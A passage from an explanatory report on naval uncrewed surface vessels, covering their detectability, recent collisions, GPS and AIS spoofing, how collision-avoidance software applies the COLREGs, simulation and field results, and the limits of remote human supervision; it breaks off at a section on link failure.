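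where f is the brightness of the clear scene, A is the light scattered by the air, and t is the fraction of the scene's light that gets through. When t is 0.2, only a fifth of the contrast between a skiff and the water remains. Software that finds skiffs in such pictures can cope with faint contrast, but it may still fail with spray on the lens or a hull that keeps disappearing behind waves. A navy that is offered a detection rate should ask which boats it refers to, at what distance and in what sea state, and how many false alarms came with it.

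### The Lake Erie collision

On 10 August 2024, a motor yacht ran over a research USV on Lake Erie. *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the findings of the investigation, which the NTSB published on 27 October 2026. The USV was a SeaTrac SP-48, 15.7 feet (4.8 metres) long, owned by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. Only about a foot (30 centimetres) of its hull showed above the water, and it had no horn or other sound signal.

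The boat's software only steered it back to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet (46 metres) away. The software could not assess traffic or move the boat out of the way. A remote pilot was monitoring the boat passively from home, with its navigation cameras switched off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026).

At about 19:12, an hour before sunset, the 45-foot (14-metre) yacht approached at about 20 knots through three-foot waves. Its operator had been boating for six decades but never saw the USV. The collision destroyed the USV, fouled one of the yacht's propellers and threw the operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. The USV was worth about $186,000, and the yacht sustained about $100,000 in damage.

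Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, reports that the yacht had no AIS, its radar mast was folded down, and its operator was not monitoring the radio or an electronic chart. None of this broke the rules for a boat of that size. Accounts differ on whether the equipment would have helped. The Maritime Executive writes that AIS would have revealed the USV, while Schuler reports that the radar and AIS typical of leisure boats in the area were unlikely to detect it. Both could be right if the USV was transmitting but few boats nearby had a receiver. The NTSB thought its fibreglass hull would have returned little radar energy in any case.

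The investigators concluded that the USV's low visibility and inadequate monitoring had in effect left it without a proper lookout. Its cameras were off, so this holds even if cameras can count as a lookout. Better monitoring might still not have prevented the collision, because a pilot who saw the yacht coming had no horn to sound and the yacht's operator would not have heard a radio call. The USV had no collision-avoidance software, so the collision is evidence only about passive supervision of a basic station-keeping program.

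The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the Coast Guard to set national standards for how detectable USVs must be and how they avoid collisions, and to write those standards into federal regulations. It recommended that NOAA require its USVs to be detectable by other boats in their operating area, test whether they are, and match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual level of autonomy, mode and location. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see. The NTSB cannot compel any of the three to act. The Coast Guard has had draft policies on uncrewed vessels since 2020 and 2021, and Swanson reports that it had not published them when the investigation ended.

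A similar collision happened in the North Sea on 19 September 2025, when a vessel taking technicians to a wind turbine hit X18, a 4.58-metre survey USV. X18 sank, and the larger vessel, with six people aboard, returned to port taking on water. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from the UK's marine accident investigators, records clear skies, a low sun and a swell of only half a metre. MAIB has not yet published the causes, or who or what was steering X18. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from a confidential reporting programme, describes what appears to be the same accident without naming the vessels. It says the transfer vessel's crew was heading into the sun's reflection and did not see the USV's low hull. CHIRP also doubted that the crew was using radar and AIS effectively. USV operators therefore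 cannot count on other crews to spot a boat that is hard to see.

### Hiding from an enemy without hiding from a ferry

Navies, unlike NOAA, often have reason to hide their boats. A low, dark hull with no lights or AIS is as hard for a fisherman to see as it is for an enemy gunner. Hiding also weakens the USV's own lookout, because a boat in radio silence may have its radar off too and rely on cameras and other vessels' AIS messages. In heavy rain, it may then miss a skiff.

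The COLREGs require warships to show lights at night like other vessels, but the international rules on AIS do not apply to them. US Navy warships used to routinely sail without broadcasting on AIS. In 2017 two of its destroyers, *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain*, collided with merchant ships, and 17 sailors died. Investigators mainly blamed poor seamanship, but the Navy also told its ships to start broadcasting in busy waters. The case for broadcasting is stronger for a Corsair than for a destroyer because a Corsair is far harder to see.

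In peacetime, the simplest option is to make the USV fully visible, with lights, a bright mast, a horn, AIS and a radar reflector, a metal shape that strengthens the echo. After the cutter collision, the NTSB encouraged small boats to use reflectors (*Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*, 2023). All this equipment is cheap, and a navy can remove it or turn it off when war comes. This visibility reduces secrecy, because anyone can record AIS messages for months and work out the patrol routes. Lights, colour and sound deserve priority, since they are the only signals that reach a boat with no electronics.

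A navy can also warn mariners by radio and printed notice. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Coast Guard said it had found operators running uncrewed craft in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports without telling the officers in charge there. The Coast Guard strongly recommended that operators notify those officers in advance. A notice to mariners can give an area and a time without revealing the mission. But many leisure sailors and fishermen will never hear or read it, and if it covers a whole gulf for six months, even those who do will stop paying attention.

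Closing an area gives stronger protection and suits a short trial or a weapons test. The burden falls mostly on fishermen and ferry passengers, who lose time, and the navy needs patrol boats to keep people out. The law lets a coastal state temporarily suspend innocent passage in parts of its territorial sea for security reasons, but not transit passage. It therefore could not close the shipping route through Hormuz in this way, even though a mistake there could do great harm.

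A crewed escort can show lights, answer the radio and keep a human lookout. This makes sense when a new boat first leaves harbour. A permanent escort cancels most of the savings, exposes sailors to danger again and shows an enemy where the USV is. Putting a small crew aboard the USV has similar drawbacks. The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes Rear Admiral Casey Moton, who then ran the US Navy's uncrewed vessel programme, as saying he did not want such a crew to become a "crutch".

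For routine peacetime patrols, full visibility protects the most people for the least money, and a navy would need a specific reason to give it up, which it may have in war. But if other traffic cannot see the boat, the boat's own sensors have to detect all of it, and the boat should slow down and keep away from ferry routes and fishing grounds. The COLREGs allow a vessel to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger, but that exception hardly covers sailing without lights every night.

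### Jamming and false positions

All these measures become less reliable when positions are false. A boat gets its own position from satellite navigation, and other ships use it to work out the positions they broadcast over AIS. Jamming drowns out the weak satellite signals with radio noise, while spoofing imitates them and produces a wrong position. In June 2017, receivers on at least 20 ships in the eastern Black Sea placed them at an airport. AIS messages can also be fabricated. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa.

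In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, interference disrupted the position data of hundreds of ships a day in and around the Gulf. On 17 June, two tankers, *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz and caught fire, although both had people on the bridge who could keep a visual lookout. The Emirati authorities blamed a navigational misjudgement, and nobody has shown that jamming was the cause.

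A USV whose position is 500 metres wrong can follow its waypoints exactly and still run aground. Its radar, cameras and lidar measure distance and direction from the boat itself, so they still show correctly where a skiff is relative to the boat. Combining their data with AIS is less reliable, because each AIS report now lies 500 metres from the matching radar echo, and the software may count every ship twice. If all the AIS reports are displaced by the same distance in the same direction, the boat's own position is probably wrong, whereas a single displaced report is probably itself at fault. A remote operator sees the same false position on her chart, but she can check it by comparing the video with the charted coastline.

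Leidos says Seahawk has followed waypoints without GPS. This is relevant to the danger of running aground, but it does not show that the ship can recognise false AIS messages. In May 2026 the IMO included authentication of AIS messages in its standards for the VHF data exchange system, a newer ship radio system. Authentication would let recipients check who sent a message, which would expose an invented warship. It would not help with a real ship whose GPS receiver has been spoofed, because that ship would send a false position with a valid signature.

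## Avoiding collision in crowded water

Once a USV has a track for every vessel nearby, a person or a program must decide whether to hold course, turn or slow down. The COLREGs govern that decision in every mode of control. A remote operator can apply them much as an officer on a ship's bridge would. Software needs them in a form it can calculate, but *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) points out that the 41 rules lack measurable quantities for judging whether a manoeuvre complied.

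### What the steering rules require

Rule 6 requires a safe speed, at which a vessel can act effectively and stop within a suitable distance. Stopping distance can be calculated. A boat that takes five seconds to react and then slows by half a metre per second every second can stop within 200 metres from about 23 knots. It is harder to judge whether the boat will detect a skiff at 200 metres in rain, at dusk, among fishing boats.

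Rule 8, reproduced in the U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland*, requires a vessel to act in ample time and make a change large enough for the other vessel's crew to notice by eye or on radar. The rule discourages a series of small changes because the crew may miss each one. A vessel that needs more time to assess the situation must slow down or stop.

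Separate rules cover three kinds of encounter between powered vessels in sight of each other. When two vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side. When they cross, the vessel that has the other to starboard gives way and should avoid passing ahead of it. A vessel that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out from its side) is overtaking and must keep clear until it is well past. A later change in bearing does not turn overtaking into crossing, so software has to record how the encounter began.

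Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel may depart from its course and speed once the other vessel is clearly failing to act, and it must do so once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. The rule gives no time or distance for either step. A stand-on vessel that acts early in a crossing should not turn to port for a vessel on its port side, since that vessel may be about to turn to starboard.

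Fishing vessels have priority over powered vessels when their gear restricts their movement, which a few trolling lines do not. Sailing vessels and vessels that cannot manoeuvre freely also have priority over powered ones. In narrow channels and traffic lanes, fishing vessels lose some of this priority because they must not impede ships following the channel or lane.

A vessel in a narrow channel keeps to the starboard edge. Vessels under 20 metres must not impede ships that can navigate safely only inside the channel, or powered ships following a traffic lane. A 7.3-metre Corsair must therefore leave a tanker in the Dover Strait plenty of room from the start, but this rule does not apply to the 41-metre Seahawk. If a risk of collision develops anyway, the tanker must still follow the ordinary steering rules. A vessel crossing the lanes should keep its heading as close to a right angle as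 practicable. Heading is the direction the bow points, so software that angles the boat into a tidal stream to keep a straight track over the seabed may break this rule.

Besides making an exception for immediate danger, Rule 2 requires the precautions of ordinary seamanship, even from a vessel that obeys every other rule. For example, a good seaman slows down near a fleet of children's sailing dinghies even if none of them is yet on a collision course.

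| Duty | What a programmer can write as numbers | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed (Rule 6) | Stopping distance at each speed | How far ahead the boat can reliably detect small craft today |
| Early, obvious action (Rule 8) | A minimum turn and a latest time to begin it | Whether the other crew will notice and understand it |
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | 22.5 degrees behind the beam | When the vessel is "past and clear" |
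| Head-on (Rule 14) | A sector around the bow, though the rule gives no angle | How wide to make the sector |
| Crossing (Rule 15) | The starboard sector, back to 112.5 degrees from the bow | Whether there is room to pass behind |
| Standing on (Rule 17) | The course and speed to hold | When the other vessel is plainly not going to act |
| Channels and lanes (Rules 9 and 10) | The 20-metre limit, lane directions, the crossing angle | What counts as narrow, and what impedes a ship |
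| Priority for fishing (Rule 18) | The order of priority | Whether a boat is fishing and where its nets lie |
| Good seamanship (Rule 2) | Very little | Nearly all of it |

Researchers disagree even about geometric rules, such as which angles count as a head-on meeting. Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, report that earlier studies set the head-on sector at 5 or 15 degrees either side of the bow. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, use 10 degrees. If an oncoming ship is 12 degrees to port of the bow, a program using 15 degrees treats the meeting as head-on and turns to starboard, while a program using 5 or 10 degrees treats it as a crossing and holds course.

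### How close, and how soon

Officers and programs both measure the danger with two quantities. The **closest point of approach (CPA)** is the distance at which two vessels will pass if neither changes course or speed. The time left until then is the **TCPA**. Let **r** be the other vessel's position relative to the USV, and **v** the USV's velocity minus the other vessel's velocity. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, give the standard formulas:

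TCPA = (**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** − **v** × TCPA|

The dot means multiplying the two eastward parts, multiplying the two northward parts, and adding the results.

Suppose a USV is heading north at 20 knots. A ferry 1.5 nautical miles east and 2.0 north of it is heading west at 12 knots. Then **r** is (1.5, 2.0) and **v** is (12, 20). The dot product is 18 + 40 = 58, and |**v**|² is 144 + 400 = 544, so the TCPA is 58/544 of an hour, or 6.4 minutes. By then the ferry will be 0.22 nautical miles east and 0.13 south of the USV, which makes the CPA 0.26 nautical miles (about 480 metres).

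The ferry is on the USV's starboard side, so the USV must give way. If it carries on, it will cross about 0.3 miles in front of the ferry. A 10-degree turn to starboard would be worse, cutting the closest point of approach (CPA) to about 100 metres, because the USV would neither get across in time nor pass safely behind. An immediate 40-degree turn would raise the CPA to 0.92 miles and take the USV behind the ferry.

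A program that simply maximised CPA would choose a 40-degree turn to port, which would give an even larger CPA of about 1.6 miles. But the USV would then cross the ferry's bow, which it should avoid under Rule 15. If the ferry's captain became worried and turned to starboard, as Rule 17 encourages, the ferry would head into the same water as the USV.

A trawler could also be stopped with its nets out 1.0 mile east and 1.2 miles north of the USV, almost exactly 40 degrees to starboard. The turn that was right for the ferry would then take the USV into the trawler in 4.7 minutes.

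Slowing to 5 knots on the original course solves both problems. The ferry crosses ahead with a CPA of about 1.27 miles, and the USV later passes the trawler at 1.0 mile. These distances are for an immediate drop in speed. If the speed falls steadily over a minute, the ferry's CPA is about 1.15 miles, which is still comfortable. If the operator or the software waits three minutes before slowing, the ferry's CPA falls much further, to about 0.58 miles.

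If there is open water to the east, a 90-degree turn to starboard would also work, clearing the ferry by 2.0 miles and the trawler by 1.2. The ferry's captain would see the turn immediately, whereas a change of speed takes longer to show on radar, so an operator who slows the USV should also radio the ferry's captain.

### How software chooses a manoeuvre

The oldest method is rule-based logic. The program calculates the closest point of approach and the time until it for every track, and flags tracks whose values fall below set limits. It classifies each encounter by bearing and heading, looks up which vessel must give way, and carries out the prescribed manoeuvre until the other vessel is clear. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) adds time limits. If an encounter lasts longer than a set period, the give-way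 vessel must turn within a second period and remove the risk of collision within twice that second period.

This approach always produces the same action from the same inputs, and an investigator can trace the reason for it, an advantage Liu and colleagues also note. But it handles one pair of vessels at a time, so in the trawler case it would produce two separate answers. Near the boundary between categories, a small error in bearing can also make it misclassify a crossing as a head-on meeting. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes one remedy, fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no categories with degrees such as "strongly avoid" and "slightly adjust".

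The **velocity obstacle** method works with velocities instead of categories. The program draws a safety circle around the other vessel, say half a mile in radius. Seen from the USV, 2.5 miles away, the circle around the ferry extends 11.5 degrees either side of the ferry's bearing of 37 degrees. The USV's velocity relative to the ferry points along 31 degrees, inside that cone, so the USV will enter the circle. Slowing to 5 knots turns the relative velocity to 67 degrees, well outside the cone. The trawler is stationary, so its cone rules out any heading between about 21 and 58 degrees. The program removes all the forbidden velocities and picks the remaining one closest to the planned velocity.

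A velocity outside every cone is certainly safe only if the other vessels keep their course and speed and the USV can change its own velocity instantly. Patil and colleagues relax these assumptions a little. They widen the cones to allow for sensor error, limit how fast the USV can change speed, and add constraints that force it to pass on the side the COLREGs prefer. They also cover shallow areas with circles, which the method can treat like stationary ships. In their two examples, the circles covered about 30% more area than the shallows, and in a narrow channel this extra area could block water the USV needs.

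If no safe velocity remains, their program stops the boat. Stopping is often sensible, but other boats can hit a stopped boat, as happened in 2025 when two uncrewed boats collided during a US Navy test off California.

**Model predictive control** looks further ahead. The program uses a model of the boat to simulate many possible sequences of steering and thrust, and predicts where the other vessels will be. It scores each sequence for collisions, broken rules and lost time, carries out only the first step of the best plan, and starts again a moment later. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that tests 1,000 sequences covering the next ten seconds, always including braking and going slowly, and blends the best of them. On the test boats, the penalty was 10,000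 points for a collision and 1,000 for a broken rule. People had to choose these penalties, which stand in for a mariner's judgment.

Predictive control can account for how slowly a heavy boat turns, which simple velocity obstacles ignore. Its plans are safe only for the period they cover, and only if its predictions are right. A ten-second plan would not include the ferry until the last moments. A program that plans ten minutes ahead has far more possibilities to calculate, and other vessels are much more likely to change course in that time.

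In **reinforcement learning**, a program practises in simulation. It tries an action, receives a reward or a penalty, and adjusts a neural network so that rewarded actions become more likely. Zhang and colleagues trained a network over five million steps, giving it 200 points for reaching the goal and deducting 300 for a collision. The finished network takes about a millisecond to choose an action, but the network alone does not guarantee that the action is safe. Liu and colleagues point out that its performance depends on which situations the training covered and how well the learned behaviour carries over to a real boat.

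Developers therefore add a second program that blocks or corrects dangerous actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that theirs keeps the boat at a minimum distance from another ship, but the proof covers only one other ship and assumes that a safe action always exists. In dense traffic their program may relax the safety limit in return for a penalty, so the guarantee is weakest in the most crowded water.

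### Results in simulation

Trevisan and colleagues found that how the software predicts other boats' behavior matters a great deal. They simulated boats on maps of Amsterdam's canals. Three versions of their planner planned for all the boats together and allowed for their reactions to one another. These versions completed all 780 runs, 600 with two boats and 180 with four, with no collisions or deadlocks and only three rule violations.

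In a fourth version, each boat assumed that the others would hold their course. With two boats, this version completed 92 of 100 head-on encounters and 98 of 100 crossings, but broke the rules 59 times. In a quarter of the head-on runs, both boats turned left when both should have turned right. With four boats, 18 of 60 runs ended in a collision or a deadlock. The successful versions had an easier task than a USV would have at sea, because every boat ran the same planner and knew exactly where the others were.

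Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when tracking goes wrong. Their simulated two-metre boats crossed a 32-metre square among three to six others. For three seconds in each run, the position reports were two seconds old and much less accurate than the software assumed. The learned program reached its goal in 91% of runs and collided in 8%. A predictive controller that followed the COLREGs reached its goal in 34% and collided in 61%. The controller took about 300 milliseconds per decision, while the simulation advanced in 100-millisecond steps. With ten other boats, more than in its training, the learned program succeeded in 82% of runs with its safety layer switched on.

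Predictive control succeeded in 34% of runs in one simulation and 100% in another, so these results do not show that learning beats prediction. The particular program and the difficulty of the test matter more than the type of method. No navy would accept a collision in one run out of twelve, although Zhang and colleagues deliberately made their traffic much denser than in a normal strait.

Müller and colleagues measured how often programs obeyed the rules in encounters between two vessels on the open sea. They trained one program on random encounters and others on encounters that a search program had designed to make them break the rules. In 10,000 random test scenarios, the first program obeyed the rules in 78% of the cases where a rule applied, and the others in about 90%. In 10,000 scenarios designed to provoke violations, the figures were 36% and about 72%. Counting the runs in which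 no rule applied raises every program's score on the random test to about 96%. A navy that is offered a compliance rate should therefore ask in how many of the runs a rule applied.

However, the specially trained programs reached their destination in only about 45% of runs on the random test, compared with 75% for the ordinary program. They made wider detours to avoid other vessels. This may be acceptable for a patrol boat with hours to spare, but a commander in a hurry might be tempted to switch to the ordinary program, which follows the rules less closely.

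### Results on the water

Trevisan and colleagues also tested their planner on two boats on a lake in Delft. The boats met ten times head-on and ten times crossing, without colliding or breaking any rules. Onboard software planned the routes and steered, despite wind, small waves and errors in the boats' estimated positions. These tests are evidence that the planner works outside a simulation and runs fast enough on a small computer.

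The test conditions were still much simpler than those in a busy strait. The boats were 90 centimetres long, weighed about 15 kilograms and went no faster than 0.3 metres per second. A USV at 20 knots is 34 times faster. Relative to its length, a Corsair at that speed still moves about four times as fast as the test boats, and it is far heavier to stop. The test boats did not have to detect each other, because they exchanged positions over WiFi. Both ran the same software, and no encounter involved a third vessel. In a separate timing test on a newer processor, planning for two boats took 81 milliseconds, within the 100 available, but planning for five took 212. Twenty encounters are also too few to show that failures are rare.

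Dietrich and colleagues tested a warning program with model boats moving at up to 0.4 metres per second in artificial waves of varying strength. The program calculates the range of positions the other vessel could reach and warns when a head-on or crossing rule is about to apply, but it does not choose manoeuvres. They found that it detected risk better than a commonly used measure, especially in waves. A monitor of this kind could alert a remote operator or check another program's decisions, but the experiments do not show how either would respond to a warning.

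The trial closest to naval conditions used a 17-ton boat in open water. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained the boat's steering program entirely in simulation, where it reached its goal in 93% of runs along a coastline and 90% in a port. The velocity obstacle method alone succeeded in 70% and 67% of runs, respectively. On the real boat, the program chose a heading once a second at a fixed speed of 10 knots, while a qualified operator on board stood ready to take over.

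Cui and colleagues report that the boat reached its goals smoothly and without collision. The coastline and stationary obstacles existed only on its computer, but the program also accounted for real ships broadcasting on AIS. The paper does not report the number of trials or close encounters, or measure compliance with the COLREGs. The trial therefore shows that a program trained in simulation can control a heavy boat, but provides little evidence of how it behaves in traffic. Because the speed was fixed, the program could not have slowed down for the ferry and the trawler.

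### When one rule's answer breaks another

Slowing down satisfies both duties in the case of the ferry and the trawler, but in other encounters no action does. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh et al., 2026) describes a vessel being overtaken by a second while a third approaches from starboard. The first vessel must hold its course and speed for the one overtaking it and turn to starboard for the one crossing. The COLREGs define these duties only for pairs of vessels. Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision above everything else, but does not specify which of the other duties to break.

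An experienced officer whose vessel is being overtaken would usually still turn for a crossing vessel, after checking what was behind. The overtaking vessel has to keep clear in any case. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) points out that it should also avoid blocking the starboard side of the vessel ahead, which may have to turn that way for someone else. Software that considers only these two vessels would have no reason to leave that space.

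Lercher and colleagues propose that regulators rank the duties in advance, except where the law sets no priority between them. The software then works out each vessel's obligations in an encounter and looks for a set of manoeuvres in which no vessel could do better under that ranking by changing its own plan. In seven test encounters with two to four vessels, they showed that every rule violation was unavoidable, either because the rule conflicted with a duty that was ranked higher or left unranked, or because no available manoeuvre could satisfy it.

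Planning with ranked rules would help investigators understand why a boat broke a rule before an accident. But nobody has yet adopted such a ranking, and the method would have to handle the dozens of vessels that a strait can contain. It also works best if the other vessels plan in a similar way, and a fisherman hauling nets has no planner. Until there is an agreed ranking, each manufacturer decides which rule to break when rules conflict, so two USVs from different companies may behave differently.

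### When other people break the rules or misread the boat

Mariners often break the collision regulations (COLREGs). According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, an analysis of 513 reported collisions found that violations were the largest contributing factor. A USV therefore needs a plan for when a ferry that should give way does not.

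In the reverse of the earlier example, the ferry comes from the west and the USV is the stand-on vessel. Three minutes before the closest approach, the ferry is 1.2 miles away and has not turned. If the USV now turns 40 degrees to starboard, the CPA rises to about 0.87 miles, and if the ferry then also turns to starboard, the two will separate further. If the USV waits until one minute before the closest approach, the same turn gives a CPA of about 0.43 miles, and less in practice because no boat turns instantly. But if the USV acts too early, it may turn just as the ferry does and confuse the ferry's captain. Rule 17 does not specify exactly when to turn, so the programmer has to decide.

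There is little evidence about how well software does this. Müller and colleagues tested only the three situations in which their vessel had to give way, and the 2022 study of reinforcement learning was limited in the same way. Trevisan and colleagues tested both roles, but their give-way boat always gave way. They report that when a human-piloted vessel ignored the rules, an earlier version of their planner stopped their boat until the other had passed. Stopping works in a canal, but in a traffic lane the ship behind may not be able to stop.

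Other people may also misunderstand a USV that is obeying the rules. A ferry captain who sees a small motorboat may assume that a person is steering it and has seen the ferry. A captain who is unsure usually sounds at least five short blasts on the horn, which most autonomous systems cannot yet interpret. A program that reconsiders its decision every second can add to the confusion by making the series of small turns that Rule 8 discourages. Zhang and colleagues note that velocity obstacles in particular can cause such wavering. One large turn, held until the other vessel is clear, is easier for other crews to understand, even if it takes a few minutes longer.

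In a war zone, a captain may take the USV for a weapon. A stand-on USV that holds its course towards a tanker at 20 knots is following Rule 17, but to the tanker's crew it looks like the start of an attack. The crew may swerve, or armed guards may open fire. A navy can reduce this danger by slowing its USVs near merchant ships, passing well behind them even when the USV would be the stand-on vessel, and having an operator speak to the crews by radio. To comply with the COLREGs, the USV would have to slow down or change course early, before any risk of collision exists and the duty to hold its course begins.

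An enemy could also exploit a USV's compliance with the collision rules. Müller and colleagues used a search program to create awkward scenarios in which the other vessel had to keep to the rules. The ordinarily trained program still broke the rules in nearly two-thirds of the encounters where they applied. A hostile crew could look for similar weaknesses by experimenting. By repeatedly approaching from starboard, a few fishing boats could push a USV towards shallow water or bring it to a halt. An operator watching the screen might recognise the pattern after the second or third approach, but a program that treats each encounter as new would keep giving way.

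## Supervising boats from a distance and losing contact with them

An operator can recognise a pattern of hostile approaches only if she is watching the right boat and its data link is working. Neither is certain, because navies want one person to supervise several boats and a wartime enemy will try to cut the links.

### What the supervisor sees and can do

The supervisor's main display is usually an electronic chart showing each boat, its planned track and the vessels its sensors have detected, often with the closest point of approach (CPA) for each. Other windows show video, radar and the state of the engine, fuel and data link. The supervisor can move a waypoint, slow or stop the boat, or steer it directly. The MASS Code requires an immediate override, but any delay in the data link also delays the override command.

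*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* divides the operator's work into monitoring, supervision, intervention and direct control. It also distinguishes between a backup operator, who keeps assessing the traffic and decides when to take over, and a passive operator, who stays on standby until the software requests intervention. Passive supervision works only if the software can detect when it needs help. If it misidentifies a skiff as part of the cargo ship behind it, it will not send a request. The boat in the Lake Erie collision could not assess traffic at all, so it could not alert its passive pilot to a dangerous situation.

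An officer on a ship's bridge can see the whole horizon by turning her head. She feels the hull slam into a wave and slows down, and she hears a horn without switching on a microphone. A remote operator may see a 60-degree slice of the horizon on a screen that stays level while the boat pitches. The boat compresses its video to save bandwidth, which removes fine detail first and may erase a distant skiff. Nobody is aboard to wipe salt off the lens or cut a rope from the propeller. But the operator is dry and rested, has a thermal picture beside the ordinary one, and can ask a colleague to look at the screen.

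Some centres may add three-dimensional displays or small aerial drones that scan the water ahead, but the extra images help only if the operator can make sense of them. Researchers use the term **situation awareness** for perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and predicting what it will do next. An operator can see every vessel on her screen and still not realise that two are towing a net between them.

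### How long a takeover takes

Most evidence on takeover time, the delay between a request for help and a person taking control, comes from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving studies, found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. In 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, the means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when distracted by a demanding task.

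Taking over an automated boat takes longer than taking over an automated car. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) cites the first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), which suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A driver is already in the car and facing the road, whereas a remote operator may first have to work out which boat needs attention, open its video and recall where it was going. Inland barges are much slower than naval USVs, so these experiments are better evidence of how long people need to take over than of how long they would have with a fast boat.

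Suppose a USV at 35 knots meets a ferry at 25 knots head-on. They close at 60 knots, or one nautical mile a minute, so if the USV detects the ferry at three miles, they will collide in three minutes if neither changes course or speed. The times in the table are assumptions, and the second is loosely based on the inland experiments.

| Step | Time taken | Time elapsed | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
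| Software confirms the track and sounds the alarm | 15 s | 15 s | 2.75 miles |
| Operator finds the right boat and understands the encounter | 25 s | 40 s | 2.33 miles |
| Operator checks for other traffic and decides | 20 s | 60 s | 2.00 miles |
| Link delay, for the picture and the command together | 2 s | 62 s | 1.97 miles |
| Boat turns 40 degrees to starboard | 10 s | 72 s | 1.80 miles |

If the ferry holds its course, the two vessels then pass a comfortable 0.7 miles or so apart. But if the operator is helping another boat and answers the alarm 90 seconds late, only 0.3 miles remain when the turn is complete, and the USV passes about 220 metres from a ferry that may be 200 metres long. If rain reduces the detection range to one mile, the vessels meet after 60 seconds and the operator cannot finish in time, so the software has to turn the boat without her.

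The link delay is the smallest item in the table, so a faster satellite connection would gain almost no time. Slowing the USV to 10 knots would extend the three minutes to just over five.

### Attention and trust

These times assume an alert operator. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked servicemen to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in steps and to report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later one. Mackworth was investigating why radar operators missed submarines, and a supervisor watching six boats that seldom require intervention has a similar job. Her screens are more varied than a bare dial, so her performance may drop less, but a navy would be unwise to rely on that when planning four-hour watches.

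Reliable software can also make supervision worse. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had a few dozen volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engines. The volunteers caught about four-fifths of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about a third when its reliability stayed constant, because they had stopped checking. A USV that avoids every ferry for three months may make its operator complacent in the same way. An operator who trusts the software too little and keeps interrupting a sound manoeuvre will produce small turns that confuse other crews.

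According to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, operators act unsafely mostly during handovers and emergencies. It recommends displays that show the risk on the chart and name the collision-avoidance rule the software is applying, so that an operator who takes over understands why the boat was manoeuvring as it was. It also proposes measuring operators' workload, for instance from brain activity, and adjusting how much the software explains. While that is still a proposal, control centres can already rotate operators every half hour and stage occasional false emergencies to keep them attentive.

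### How many boats one person can supervise

The US Navy wants to control several USVs from one station. *Foundation models on the bridge* reports no published demonstration that one person can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions, and it cites a controlled study in which operators did worse with three. Navies may have better results that they keep secret, but outsiders have no reason to assume that they do.

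A common formula in robotics gives an upper limit:

N = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

**Neglect time** is how long a boat can safely run without attention, and **interaction time** is how long each intervention takes. A boat in open water might run for nine minutes and then need one minute of attention, so one person could supervise ten such boats. Near a ferry port, a boat might run for two minutes and then need two minutes of attention, so one person could supervise only two. These limits are optimistic because they assume that no two boats need attention at the same time.

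In practice they do not. If six boats each need help 10% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that two or more need it at once is

1 − 0.9⁶ − (6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵) = 0.114

or about 11%. Over an eight-hour watch, that is 55 minutes during which at least one boat is waiting. A second operator would cut the share of time with a boat waiting to under 2%.

Crowded water makes this worse because each boat needs help more often. If each needs help 25% of the time instead of 10%, two or more boats need help at once 47% of the time. Boats also tend to need help at the same time, because fog covers all six, a fishing fleet leaves port at the same hour every morning, and one jammer can affect every link. Suppose each boat needs help 40% of the time in the busiest fifth of the day and 2.5% of the time otherwise. The average is still 10%, but in the busy hours two or more boats need help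 77% of the time. A second operator would not be enough, since three or more boats would need help 46% of the time in those hours. A navy should therefore set the number of boats per person for the worst hour in the operating area, and move boats out of the area if it cannot provide enough people.

Better software would lengthen the neglect time. *Foundation models on the bridge* tests the use of a vision-language model (software that interprets pictures in words) to recognise hazards and pick a safety manoeuvre. The experiments covered a single vessel, and the paper describes the system as a step towards supervising several.

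### When the link fails

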